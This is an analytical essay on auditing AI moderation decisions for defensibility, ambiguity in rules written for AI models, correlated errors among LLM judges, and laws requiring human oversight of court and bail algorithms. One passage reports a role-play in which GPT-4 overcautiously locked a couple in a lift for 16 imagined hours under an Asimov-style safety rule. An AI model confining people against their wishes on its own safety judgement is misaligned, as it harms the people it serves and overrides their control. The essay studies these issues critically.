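Developers usually test moderation software by comparing its decisions with those of human moderators on the same posts. This works when every post has one right answer. Suppose a forum has 100 posts: 70 are clear, and 30 could defensibly stay up or come down. Program A decides all the clear posts correctly and matches the moderators on 15 of the disputed ones. Program B gets ten clear posts wrong but matches the moderators on 25 of the disputed ones, because it has learned their habits. Both programs score 85%, although only B makes decisions that the rules can't justify.

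O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, call this problem the agreement trap. Both work at Reddit, a site with company-wide rules and thousands of forums that have their own rules and moderators. They tested a model on past posts, without using its decisions on the live site. In a sample with extra contested cases, the model disagreed with the human label on 6,760 of 19,899 posts. An audit found that the written rules could support the model's decision in 80.6% of these disagreements.

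The paper's main comparison exaggerates the gap, though. It contrasts the 87.3% of decisions that were defensible with an F1 score of 54.3%. F1 excludes posts that both the model and the moderators left up, which are most of the easy agreements. With those posts included, the model agreed with the moderators 66% of the time, so the gap is about 21 percentage points instead of 33. Some of the moderators' decisions also enforced unwritten community norms, so a decision can be defensible under the written rules and still be wrong by the community's standards.

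### The defensibility and ambiguity indices

In the audit, a model judges whether the rules can justify a proposed decision about a post, rather than making its own decision.

1. The auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, receives the post, the rules, earlier decisions from the community, and the proposed decision to remove or approve the post.
2. It writes out its reasoning and cites a rule.
3. It states how much weight the earlier decisions carry.
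4. It answers whether the rules could also support the opposite decision.
5. It rates the proposed decision as robustly defensible (a rule clearly authorises it), plausibly defensible (the rules are ambiguous but could reasonably support it) or indefensible.

The auditor has to cite a rule before it gives its rating, which makes it harder to approve a decision on a general impression. Two measures follow from its answers:

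defensibility index = decisions rated robustly or plausibly defensible / all decisions audited

ambiguity index = decisions whose opposite the rules could also support / all decisions audited

The defensibility index and the ambiguity index can both be high at once. If a park warden makes 100 decisions, the rules might support 95 of them and also support the opposite decision in 20 cases. Her defensibility index would be 95% and her ambiguity index 20%.

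The ambiguity index also picks up plain mistakes. When a decision is indefensible, the rules often support the opposite one, and the auditor answered yes in step 4 for 86 to 90% of the decisions it rated indefensible. In a sample representative of Reddit's traffic, about 8% of decisions were indefensible and the ambiguity index was 18.3%, so roughly a third of the index probably came from errors rather than disputes.

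### What more detailed rules settled

O'Herlihy and Català then tested whether clearer rules would reduce the ambiguity index. They used 37,286 decisions from r/AskReddit, a large question-and-answer forum whose moderators have refined its rules for more than a decade. The same auditor checked these decisions three times, with a more detailed version of the rules each time.

| Rules given to the auditor | Ambiguity index | Defensibility index |
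|---|---|---|
| Titles only | 18.2% | 97.4% |
| Titles and short descriptions | 8.8% | 98.0% |
| Full text with examples and exceptions | 7.4% | 98.1% |

One rule's title forbids questions that seek professional advice. Suppose someone asks nurses which symptoms people should never ignore. The title alone doesn't show whether this is a request for medical advice or an invitation to tell stories. A sentence explaining that the rule covers only questions about the user's own health would settle it.

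The ambiguity index fell most for removals, from 32.0% with titles alone to 10.2% with short descriptions. A vague title causes more doubt about removals because a moderator needs a rule to justify removing a post but can approve one simply because it breaks no rule. The full text didn't reduce the figure for removals any further, so the last improvement, from 8.8% to 7.4%, came entirely from approvals.

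Even with the full text, about 2,760 decisions remained ambiguous by this measure, including one removal in ten. Perhaps a quarter of these were plain mistakes. The rest may well depend on rules that require subjective judgement. Examples can narrow the room for that judgement but not eliminate it. In another test, the researchers planted decisions with bad justifications. Subjective rules about content were involved in 74% of the planted decisions that their checks missed and 50% of those they caught.

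O'Herlihy and Català argue against removing all ambiguity from a platform's rules, because broad rules can cover situations that nobody foresaw, while very specific ones create loopholes. On this view, the ambiguity index shows where to keep people involved as well as where to rewrite a rule.

### Choosing what to automate

The paper proposes a test for when software may make the decisions in a forum. The forum's defensibility index must be at least 90% and its ambiguity index at most 15%, based on at least 25 decisions. People would review the posts in all other forums. Reddit had not put the test into use when the paper appeared.

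Of the 270 forums with enough decisions, 77.4% passed the test, and they accounted for 78.6% of the decisions. The share of indefensible decisions was 5.66% before the test and 2.72% among the decisions it would automate. That is a reduction of about 52%, while the paper reports 64.9%. The number of indefensible automated decisions would fall by about 62%, because fewer decisions would be automated, which may explain part of the difference.

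The test seems to identify the forums where the software does badly. If both percentages describe the same set of decisions, about one in six decisions was indefensible in the forums that failed. A stricter version, with limits of 95% and 10%, would lower the share of indefensible automated decisions to 2.36%, but only 62.7% of forums would pass.

However, the test selects whole forums rather than individual cases. A forum with an ambiguity index of 14% passes, so software would decide every case there, including the one in seven where the rules seem to support either result. An organisation that wants to automate only clear cases should also escalate individual posts when the auditor finds support for both decisions.

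A single audit would be an unreliable basis for this. The researchers ran the audit 1,000 times on each of 100 cases, half of them chosen because their results were unstable. In 44 cases, the auditor rated the same decision defensible in some runs and indefensible in others, with neither rating appearing in more than 90% of runs. Reddit could repeat each audit a few times and escalate the post if the ratings differed.

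### Reading an AI system's rules as statutes

Companies also write rules, sometimes called a constitution, for their AI models. In one training method, a model judges which answers comply with the rules, and developers use those judgements to train the final model. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that when a rule is ambiguous, the training depends on which reading the judging model adopts. Courts limit this problem with precedents, appeals and accepted methods of interpretation, but the training method has no equivalent.

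They illustrate the danger with a role-play in which GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm. When told that a deadly virus had caused a lockdown, GPT-4 shut a couple in the lift for their own safety and was still refusing to let them out after 16 imagined hours.

To measure how ambiguous a rule is, He and colleagues ask a group of reasonable interpreters whether an AI system's answer complies with it. An interpreter counts as reasonable if its method relies on the rule's text, has legal or practical support, and leads to consistent reasoning. If a share p of the interpreters say yes, their disagreement is the entropy

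D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

D is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the group splits evenly. With five interpreters, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97. Averaging D over many answers gives a score for the rule.

The researchers used two groups of interpreters. The first was five openly available models given no instructions about how to read a rule. The second was a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, which applied twelve methods adapted from legal practice. These included following the ordinary meaning of the words, considering the rule's purpose, and treating anything the rule doesn't mention as outside it.

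The rules were 56 principles adapted from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models, and the answers came from real ChatGPT conversations. For 20 of the rules, the five models disagreed in more than half of the conversations.

### Limiting the methods of interpretation

The first remedy is to make all the interpreters use the same method. The researchers tried each of the twelve methods on the five rules that had divided the models most.

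| What the rule requires of an answer | Disagreement with no method | With the most effective method |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Minimise unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 |

Disagreement fell by only a quarter to a third. No method worked best for every rule. Reading for purpose was among the best methods for the rule about assumptions, but it slightly increased disagreement about human control.

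Agreement alone is also a bad reason to choose a method. If every park warden had to apply the ordinary meaning of "vehicle", they might all turn Tom's bicycle away, even though he has a good argument based on the rule's purpose. Because the method largely determines the result, someone with the authority to interpret the rule should choose the method.

### Rewriting the rule

The second remedy is to change the text. One model proposes new wordings, and Qwen2.5-32B judges sample answers under each wording, using all twelve methods. In one version, the researchers trained the rewriting model with a reward weighted 80% toward agreement and 20% toward staying close to the original wording.

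The rewritten rules were tested on 5,000 new conversations. For the five rules that had most divided the twelve methods, the best acceptable rewrites reduced average disagreement from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

Part of this success came from requiring less of the AI system. One original rule required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new rule requires only that they not "promote or condone" them. A pancake recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so reasonable interpreters could disagree about whether it complied with the original rule. It plainly complies with the new one. Most of the seven people who compared the two wordings found no substantial change in meaning. Yet an assistant that stayed neutral when asked whether torture was acceptable might satisfy the new rule while breaking the old one.

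Another version of the process, which gave no reward for staying close to the original rule, turned a rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Interpreters can easily agree on whether an answer contains a song, but the rewritten rule loses the original's purpose. He and colleagues conclude that people need to review the rewritten rules.

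### Agreement among models that learned from similar text

Both papers use language models to detect ambiguity, but models trained on similar text may interpret a rule the same way even when people disagree about it. A low score may therefore only show that the models are similar. The 30 chatbot answers about the phrase "physically restrained" did not indicate that federal appeals courts disagree about its meaning.

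Some of the best evidence for the objection comes from He and colleagues' own results. The five models disagreed about the equality rule in 94% of conversations, more than about any other rule. But when one model applied the twelve methods, that rule was the least disputed of all, with average disagreement no higher than 0.03. The torture rule was one of the most disputed under the twelve methods, though the five models disagreed about it in only 24% of conversations. Having one model apply twelve methods is therefore a poor substitute for asking different interpreters. This weakens the results on rewriting, because the same model helped choose the new wordings and judged how well they worked.

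The Reddit audit also depends on one model, and in at least one analysis that model had made the decisions it was auditing. O'Herlihy and Català reply that if the auditor simply favoured the other model's decisions, the defensibility index would be low. But an auditor that favoured the decisions would rate more of them defensible, so the high index does not rule out this bias. Their survey of 121 people is a better reply, because respondents' ratings of 30 cases correlated fairly well with the auditor's (0.66, where 1 is a perfect match).

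The objection is weaker against the r/AskReddit experiment than against the other results. A fixed blind spot would have affected all three audits, so it can't easily explain why the ambiguity index fell when the rules became more detailed. A blind spot could still make the final figure of 7.4% too low.

Using several models helps only if they differ enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. Shared training may be one cause, but a misleading question can also fool models that have nothing in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether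 models agree too much depends on how much agreement is expected, which in turn depends on how hard the questions are.

Those questions had known answers. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, studied subjective ratings, which are closer to judgments about a contested rule. Five models and three people scored 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. On how acceptable the language was, the models' scores correlated with one another about as well as people's did (0.36 in both cases), but the correlation between models and people was only 0.21. On a criterion with checkable requirements, the correlation between models and people rose to 0.42, close to the 0.47 among people. A panel of models can therefore agree with one another as much as people do while applying a different standard. Scoring an answer's quality differs from applying a rule, but the same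 problem probably arises with rules that depend on taste or tone.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) give the strongest reply in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. In their study, 13 models and three people used the same written instructions to classify texts from 14 political science studies. The models disagreed with one another mostly about the texts that also divided the people. Clearer instructions increased agreement among people and between people and models, which suggests that the improvement on r/AskReddit wasn't peculiar to one auditor. However, the three people were the researchers themselves, all doctoral students at Harvard, so they may have shared assumptions that other readers wouldn't.

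There is similar evidence from law. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) asked models questions about court opinions and let them answer "hard to say". The models were less certain on questions where three human annotators had disagreed.

### Checking the cases on which models agree

These replies show that disagreement among models is a useful warning. Nakamura and colleagues propose using it to decide which texts people should review. But an organisation that automates the rest is relying on the models' agreement, which can be misleading.

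In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 200 would divide experts. The models disagree on 120 of those 200 and on 80 of the other 800. They are six times as likely to disagree about a contested case as about a clear one, so their disagreement is a very good signal. The organisation escalates the 200 cases on which the models disagree and automates the other 800. Experts would still have disagreed on 80 of the automated cases, or one in ten.

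To estimate how many disputes it is missing, the organisation should take a random sample of the cases on which the models agree and have several experts decide each one without seeing the models' answers or each other's. If the experts split on 30 of 300 cases, the true rate of expert disagreement among cases where the models agree is probably between 7 and 14%. The experts should come from different sides of any known dispute. Three muftis from the same school might all agree with the models about a funeral prayer, but that would show only what their school teaches.

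## Laws that give a human the final decision

Lawmakers and senior judges have required a person to make the final decision, or at least to have the power to change it, in easy and disputed cases alike. They have mostly not waited for anyone to measure how contested a rule is. Several US states impose this requirement when insurers refuse to pay for treatment. The European Union and the judiciary of England and Wales have broader rules, which differ considerably in what they require of the person.

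### The judiciary's rule in England and Wales

On October 9, 2026, Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It lets judges use AI to support, but not replace, their own decisions. The tools may not decide who wins or "displace judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion", as quoted by Legal Cheek. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that the statement also reserves the assessment of evidence for judges. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable.

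The statement is a policy for the senior judges and officials who choose the software, and it isn't legislation. Judges may use only approved tools, with web access disabled, and a steering group under the lead AI judge assesses each new product. Pilots so far have covered tasks such as transcription, redaction and building chronologies. The statement complements the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which says judges must always read the underlying documents and advises against using AI for legal research or analysis. Judges don't generally have to disclose their preparatory work, so a litigant may not know whether the judge used AI.

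In 2023 Birss had ChatGPT write part of a judgment. This use was easy to supervise because, as he explained, he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable version of it. A judge would find it much harder to check a summary of evidence she hasn't read.

In immigration tribunals, it can be hard to separate helping with a decision from making it. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that the tribunals have a backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals, and that judges must issue each decision within two weeks of the hearing. Judges may use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the evidence, list the disputed issues and put that list into a template for the decision. Their instructions forbid them to use it for analysis. But suppose a man says he fears both his government and his wife's family, and the list mentions only the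 government. A judge who works through the list may dismiss his appeal without considering the family, even though Copilot didn't decide the case. She would notice the omission if she read his statement carefully, as the guidance requires, but the backlog puts her under pressure to read quickly.

The courts service says the tool focuses on transcribing decisions that judges dictate and doesn't help weigh evidence. Judges can also use it more safely by writing the decision first and then asking it whether they have missed anything the parties raised, which could catch the missing family.

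### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes certain AI systems as high-risk, including those that help a court research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to

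- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

The Act also requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 is weaker than the English statement. It ensures that someone can override the system, but it doesn't require that person to form their own view or even read the case. Either a switch or a gate, in Baum and Laux's terms, would satisfy it. The statement that final judicial decisions must remain human is in the Act's preamble. Courts use the preamble to interpret the articles, but it creates no duty by itself.

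The article also does not yet apply to software used in courts. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new date for systems used in courts is December 2, 2027, the earlier of two dates given in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may fully automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and includes safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract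 or consent, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for an organisation to get around the word "solely" by having an employee sign whatever the machine recommends. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant whom SCHUFA had scored badly. When the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain, it disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret and added that its customers made the decisions.

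The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the applicant would have had a right to an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

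The test in SCHUFA is how much the machine influenced the decision, even if a human signed it. However, the court's phrase "draws strongly" is itself open to dispute. It plainly covers a bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score, but the court set no percentage. The same reasoning might apply to a court that adopted nearly every damages figure a program suggested, though SCHUFA concerned a private credit agency and doesn't settle that.

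The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, so the same problem becomes a dispute over what "meaningful" means.

### The argument for a human decision

Supporters of these rules usually rely on some version of the following argument.

1. A person who reviews a machine's output will catch some of its errors.
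2. A person can bear responsibility for a decision, and a machine can't.
3. A person can give the reasons on which the decision rests.
4. People are readier to accept a decision as legitimate if a person made it.
5. Therefore the law should give a person the final decision.

The four premises support different laws. If only the first mattered, a court should remove the reviewer wherever she made decisions worse. The second and third require that she actually decide the case. The fourth is the most dangerous because the mere appearance of a human decision might satisfy it.

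### Ben Green's criticism of oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require that human involvement be meaningful. Green argues that all of them rely on people to judge when an algorithm is wrong, which people do badly in experiments.

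He also argues that the policies do harm. An agency can make a doubtful algorithm seem safe enough to adopt by pointing to the official who reviews it. If the algorithm goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold it can blame that official. On this view, a failed safeguard is worse than none because it makes the agency less likely to ask whether it should use the algorithm at all.

Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one was appropriate and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight worked. The public could then review and reject the plan. This is more demanding than Article 14, which requires overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is probably not enough, since doctors in Pakistan who had 20 hours of training on AI still gave worse diagnoses when its advice was bad.

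His first claim is too strong as a general rule about people, since law students using the Los Angeles court's Default Assistant corrected more than half of its errors. But the example supports his remedy, because the court learned how well reviewers did by running an experiment, and a law that only requires review gives nobody a reason to run one.

### Judges who override bail algorithms

Bail decisions offer the best evidence on what judges add to an algorithm. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge an algorithmic score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. The algorithm only predicts these events, so researchers can often check whether it was right.

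Most of these tools are simple. The Public Safety Assessment, one of the best known, adds up points for nine factors. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six pretrial tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure of accuracy. This means that if a researcher picks one defendant who got into trouble after release and one who didn't, the tool gives the first a higher score 64 to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A well-informed judge ought to be able to improve on these results.

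Dyevre and Shahvaroughi set out why she might or might not. The algorithm and the judge make predictions

algorithm = f(X)

judge = g(X, U, ε),

where X is the recorded information, such as age and criminal history. U is useful information that only the judge has, such as signs of remorse. The last term, ε, is noise, which includes her tiredness and anything about the defendant that is striking but tells her little. An override improves the prediction only if what she gains from U outweighs what she loses to ε.

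Research on risk assessment tools in courts finds that judges often override them, that the tools have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, and that there is little evidence on when overrides help. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) studied more than a million cases in Kentucky, which made a risk score a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and over time the judges went back to their old habits.

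In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) tested whether judges did better than an algorithm when they overrode it. Overrides are hard to evaluate because when a judge jails a man whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether he would have come to court. They therefore compared judges who had received similar cases more or less at random but released different shares of the defendants. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

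The successful judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked (more U, in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's terms) and to overreact less to striking events (less ε).

The finding comes from one setting, and other evidence is more favourable to judges. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed a randomised trial in which a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment in some cases and not in others. Seeing it didn't make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, but letting the algorithm decide would have made them less accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe the results of comparisons between algorithms and people as mixed.

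An override can also be deliberate. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges in Virginia systematically gave young defendants lighter sentences than their risk scores suggested. Young people reoffend more, so these overrides were poor predictions. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, and a judge who follows that practice isn't trying to make a better prediction. Even in sentencing, scoring an override as an error assumes that the judge was trying to predict reoffending, as the algorithm does.

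### Giving discretion only to the judges who use it well

If one judge in ten improves on the algorithm and most of the others do no better than chance, a court could let only that one judge override the algorithm and require the other nine to follow it. Defendants would gain, on average, from more accurate decisions, and the court would keep the information that good judges add. A milder version would let every judge override the algorithm but show each judge how their past overrides turned out.

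To do this, the court has to identify the good judges. Suppose a hundred judges have each made 50 overrides that researchers can score. Ninety of them are right half the time, and ten are right 60% of the time. If the court gives discretion to everyone who was right in at least 30 of the 50, about six of the good judges will pass, but so will about nine of the others, by luck. Most of the judges the court certifies as better than the machine will therefore be no better than it.

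If each judge had 400 overrides and the pass mark were 55%, nearly all the good judges would pass and only about two of the others would. But a court can directly score only the overrides that released somebody, so collecting 400 of those for each judge might take many years. By then the algorithm, the local crime rate and the judge would all have changed.

The court would also have to define success, including how seriously to treat a missed hearing compared with a new violent offence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that choosing the level of risk that justifies detention depends on values. Whoever made that choice would be ranking judges by the values behind it, and could take discretion away from judges who disagreed. This would threaten judicial independence, particularly if the government scored the judges.

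Defendants might also object that their chance of a human decision depended on which judge they got. This objection is weaker because judges with full discretion already release very different shares of similar defendants.

Selective discretion is of little use when the meaning of a rule is disputed, because the judges who passed the test would be the ones who agreed with whoever wrote the reference answers.

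### Responsibility and reasons

The English statement makes the judge fully accountable for what AI produces in her name. This gives her a motive to check the output, but not the time. Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Master of the Rolls (the head of civil justice in England and Wales), made this point in a lecture in Sydney in August 2026. Legal Futures' *Vos* reports his prediction that economic and time pressure would inevitably lead a judge faced with 1,000 machine recommendations to approve them.

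Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash, because that person takes the blame for a system they barely control. Blaming the judge in this way satisfies the public's wish to hold somebody to account, but it is unfair to her and does nothing for the litigant. The second premise is sound if she has the time, the information and the power to decide differently. Without them, the court service that bought the software and set her caseload is a better candidate for blame.

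The premise about reasons has a similar weakness. In the SCHUFA case, giving a person the final decision separated the decision from its reasons. The bank made the decision but couldn't explain the score behind it, while SCHUFA, which could explain the score, denied making the decision. A judge who signs a machine's recommendation can at least write reasons for it, but these might have little to do with why the machine recommended it.

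Judges themselves connect reasoning with deciding. For *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen held focus groups with 12 British judges, including five Supreme Court justices. One said that a judge sometimes sees logic leading to a result that "looks wrong" and has to look for a practical, humane one. Several doubted that AI could do this. Twelve judges with an interest in the answer can't establish what AI is capable of, but their description of their own work is more useful. If a judge notices a bad result only while working through the reasons, she is less likely to notice it under a law that gives her the final decision but lets AI supply the reasons.

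### Whether judges can oversee the system

The AI Act leaves courts to decide who oversees a high-risk AI system. *Judges-in-the-loop?* (Banks, 2026) considers the obvious candidates, the judges who use the system, and examines what they would bring to the task, including their professional duties, skills, motives and biases. Banks concludes that the job is too big for these judges alone and proposes involving judges in another way.

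Under Article 14, a judge should be able to override a recommendation and notice when the system malfunctions. Her training makes her better than most people at judging when to override, but a malfunction can be hard to detect from her own cases. Suppose a program that suggests damages for injuries gives slightly too little to people who work part-time. Each figure would look reasonable, so a judge who saw thirty a year would have no reason to suspect a problem. Someone comparing thousands of recommendations could quickly find the pattern. That person would need statistical skills and access to other judges' cases, and couldn't be a party's lawyer or work for the company that sold the program.

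Courts need both a judge and an oversight team of this kind, which can't replace the judge because it would know nothing about the particular claimant. If a rule requires only that a human approve the output, courts will tend to have the judge but no oversight team. England's central steering group could do part of the team's work, since it oversees development and deployment and hears concerns about tools already in use.

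### Experiments on perceived fairness

People consistently rate decisions by machines as less fair than the same kinds of decision by judges. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested whether putting a person in charge of the machine closes this gap. The 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but had the final say.

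On average, the hybrid eliminated the gap, even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed completely among White participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals.

In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) found much the same in an experiment with 264 people. Participants rated the fairness of a legal decision after reading that it came from a human, an AI or both. They rated the AI's decision as significantly less fair, both in how it was reached and in how it treated the people involved, and viewed the hybrid decision much like the human one. Chen and colleagues' study was about 29 times as large, so the lack of a detected difference between hybrid and human decisions here is weaker evidence that none exists. If participants were divided equally among the three sources, the experiment was likely to detect a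 difference only if it was about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

Both studies measure the reactions of people with nothing at stake. A man who has just lost his bail hearing may care much more about whether the judge read his file. One of the judges in the focus groups thought a trial helps the loser move on because he can say "I had a fair hearing", and a questionnaire about a stranger's case can't measure that effect.

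Still, the evidence supports the fourth premise, though in a way that should worry anyone who relies on it. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. Whether a hybrid deserves the trust it gains depends on what people are trusting. If they believe that a judge has considered the case when she has only clicked a button, the court has misled them, however accurate the algorithm is. If they only want a correct result, an accurate algorithm may deserve their trust, but then the judge's approval adds nothing and the court need not pretend that she decided the case.

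These results suggest that disclosure, the natural remedy, would be a weak one. If people are equally satisfied by careful and cursory review, they may not mind being told that the review was cursory. Public confidence is therefore not a reliable way to detect nominal review, and a court shouldn't cite high approval ratings as evidence that its judges are really deciding. The law has to set its own standard, and somebody has to use planted errors or a log of opened documents to check whether judges meet it.

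### The case for accepting some machine decisions

Some senior figures want to keep AI out of judging altogether. Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice, told a parliamentary committee in 2026 that AI would be "doing the laundry so that judges can do the art", according to Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026). Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports that Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, has written that AI should never replace humans in judging.

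Vos (2026) disagrees about routine cases. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, he predicts that dedicated programs will decide many of them as reliably as judges do. His example is personal injury compensation, which he regards as largely mechanical once a machine has access to every recent award. In Sydney he said that litigants might choose a decision "in minutes by a machine at little or no cost" over waiting months or years for a judge, according to Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026). He thinks litigants will come to trust machines that prove at least as reliable as people.

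He says Parliament would first have to change the law after a careful debate, and people should give up a human decision only with fully informed consent. Human judges would still make the final appellate decisions about basic rights and develop legal principles as society changes. In an earlier speech, *What a difference a year makes* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary), he worried that an AI decision reflects the state of thought at one moment, which matters more the longer courts rely on it.

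Vos says that Article 22 "seemingly prevents" automated decisions that affect a person's legal rights. Its exceptions include explicit consent and authorising legislation, the two conditions Vos sets for his plan, so it is less of an obstacle than his wording suggests. The European Convention on Human Rights may be a bigger obstacle. It entitles people to an "independent and impartial tribunal", and Vos calls it a massively difficult question whether a machine could ever be one.

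The experiments show how people feel about AI judges now, so they don't refute his prediction. The judges in the focus groups also expected attitudes to change. One judge could imagine a cheap AI tool resolving a £500 dispute over a second-hand car, but not deciding whether to take children from their parents. Another said of such family cases that "It doesn't matter whether the AI would do it better", but added that society might think differently after 15 years of AI making other decisions.

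Vos's approach is also more honest than having a judge approve a thousand recommendations from a machine. A court that openly lets a machine decide small claims, with a judge to hear appeals, tells litigants whether a machine or a judge decided their case.

His reliance on consent is less convincing. He expects that parties will agree to machine decisions at first and that "acceptance will rapidly become automatic". But someone who must choose between a machine's answer today and a judge's hearing in two years isn't choosing between them on their merits. Longer delays will lead more people to consent, and a government that saves money on judges will have little reason to shorten them. Consent would mean more if the court also had to offer a human hearing within a fixed time.

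Small claims can also raise unclear questions of law. The buyer of a £500 car may argue that a gearbox that failed after four months made the car unsatisfactory when he bought it, and competent lawyers could disagree about how long a cheap old car has to last. A machine that took the stricter view would apply it to every such dispute in the country, while a judge who took it would affect only the buyers who came before her. Since few people will appeal over £500, the senior judges who are supposed to develop the law might never see the question.
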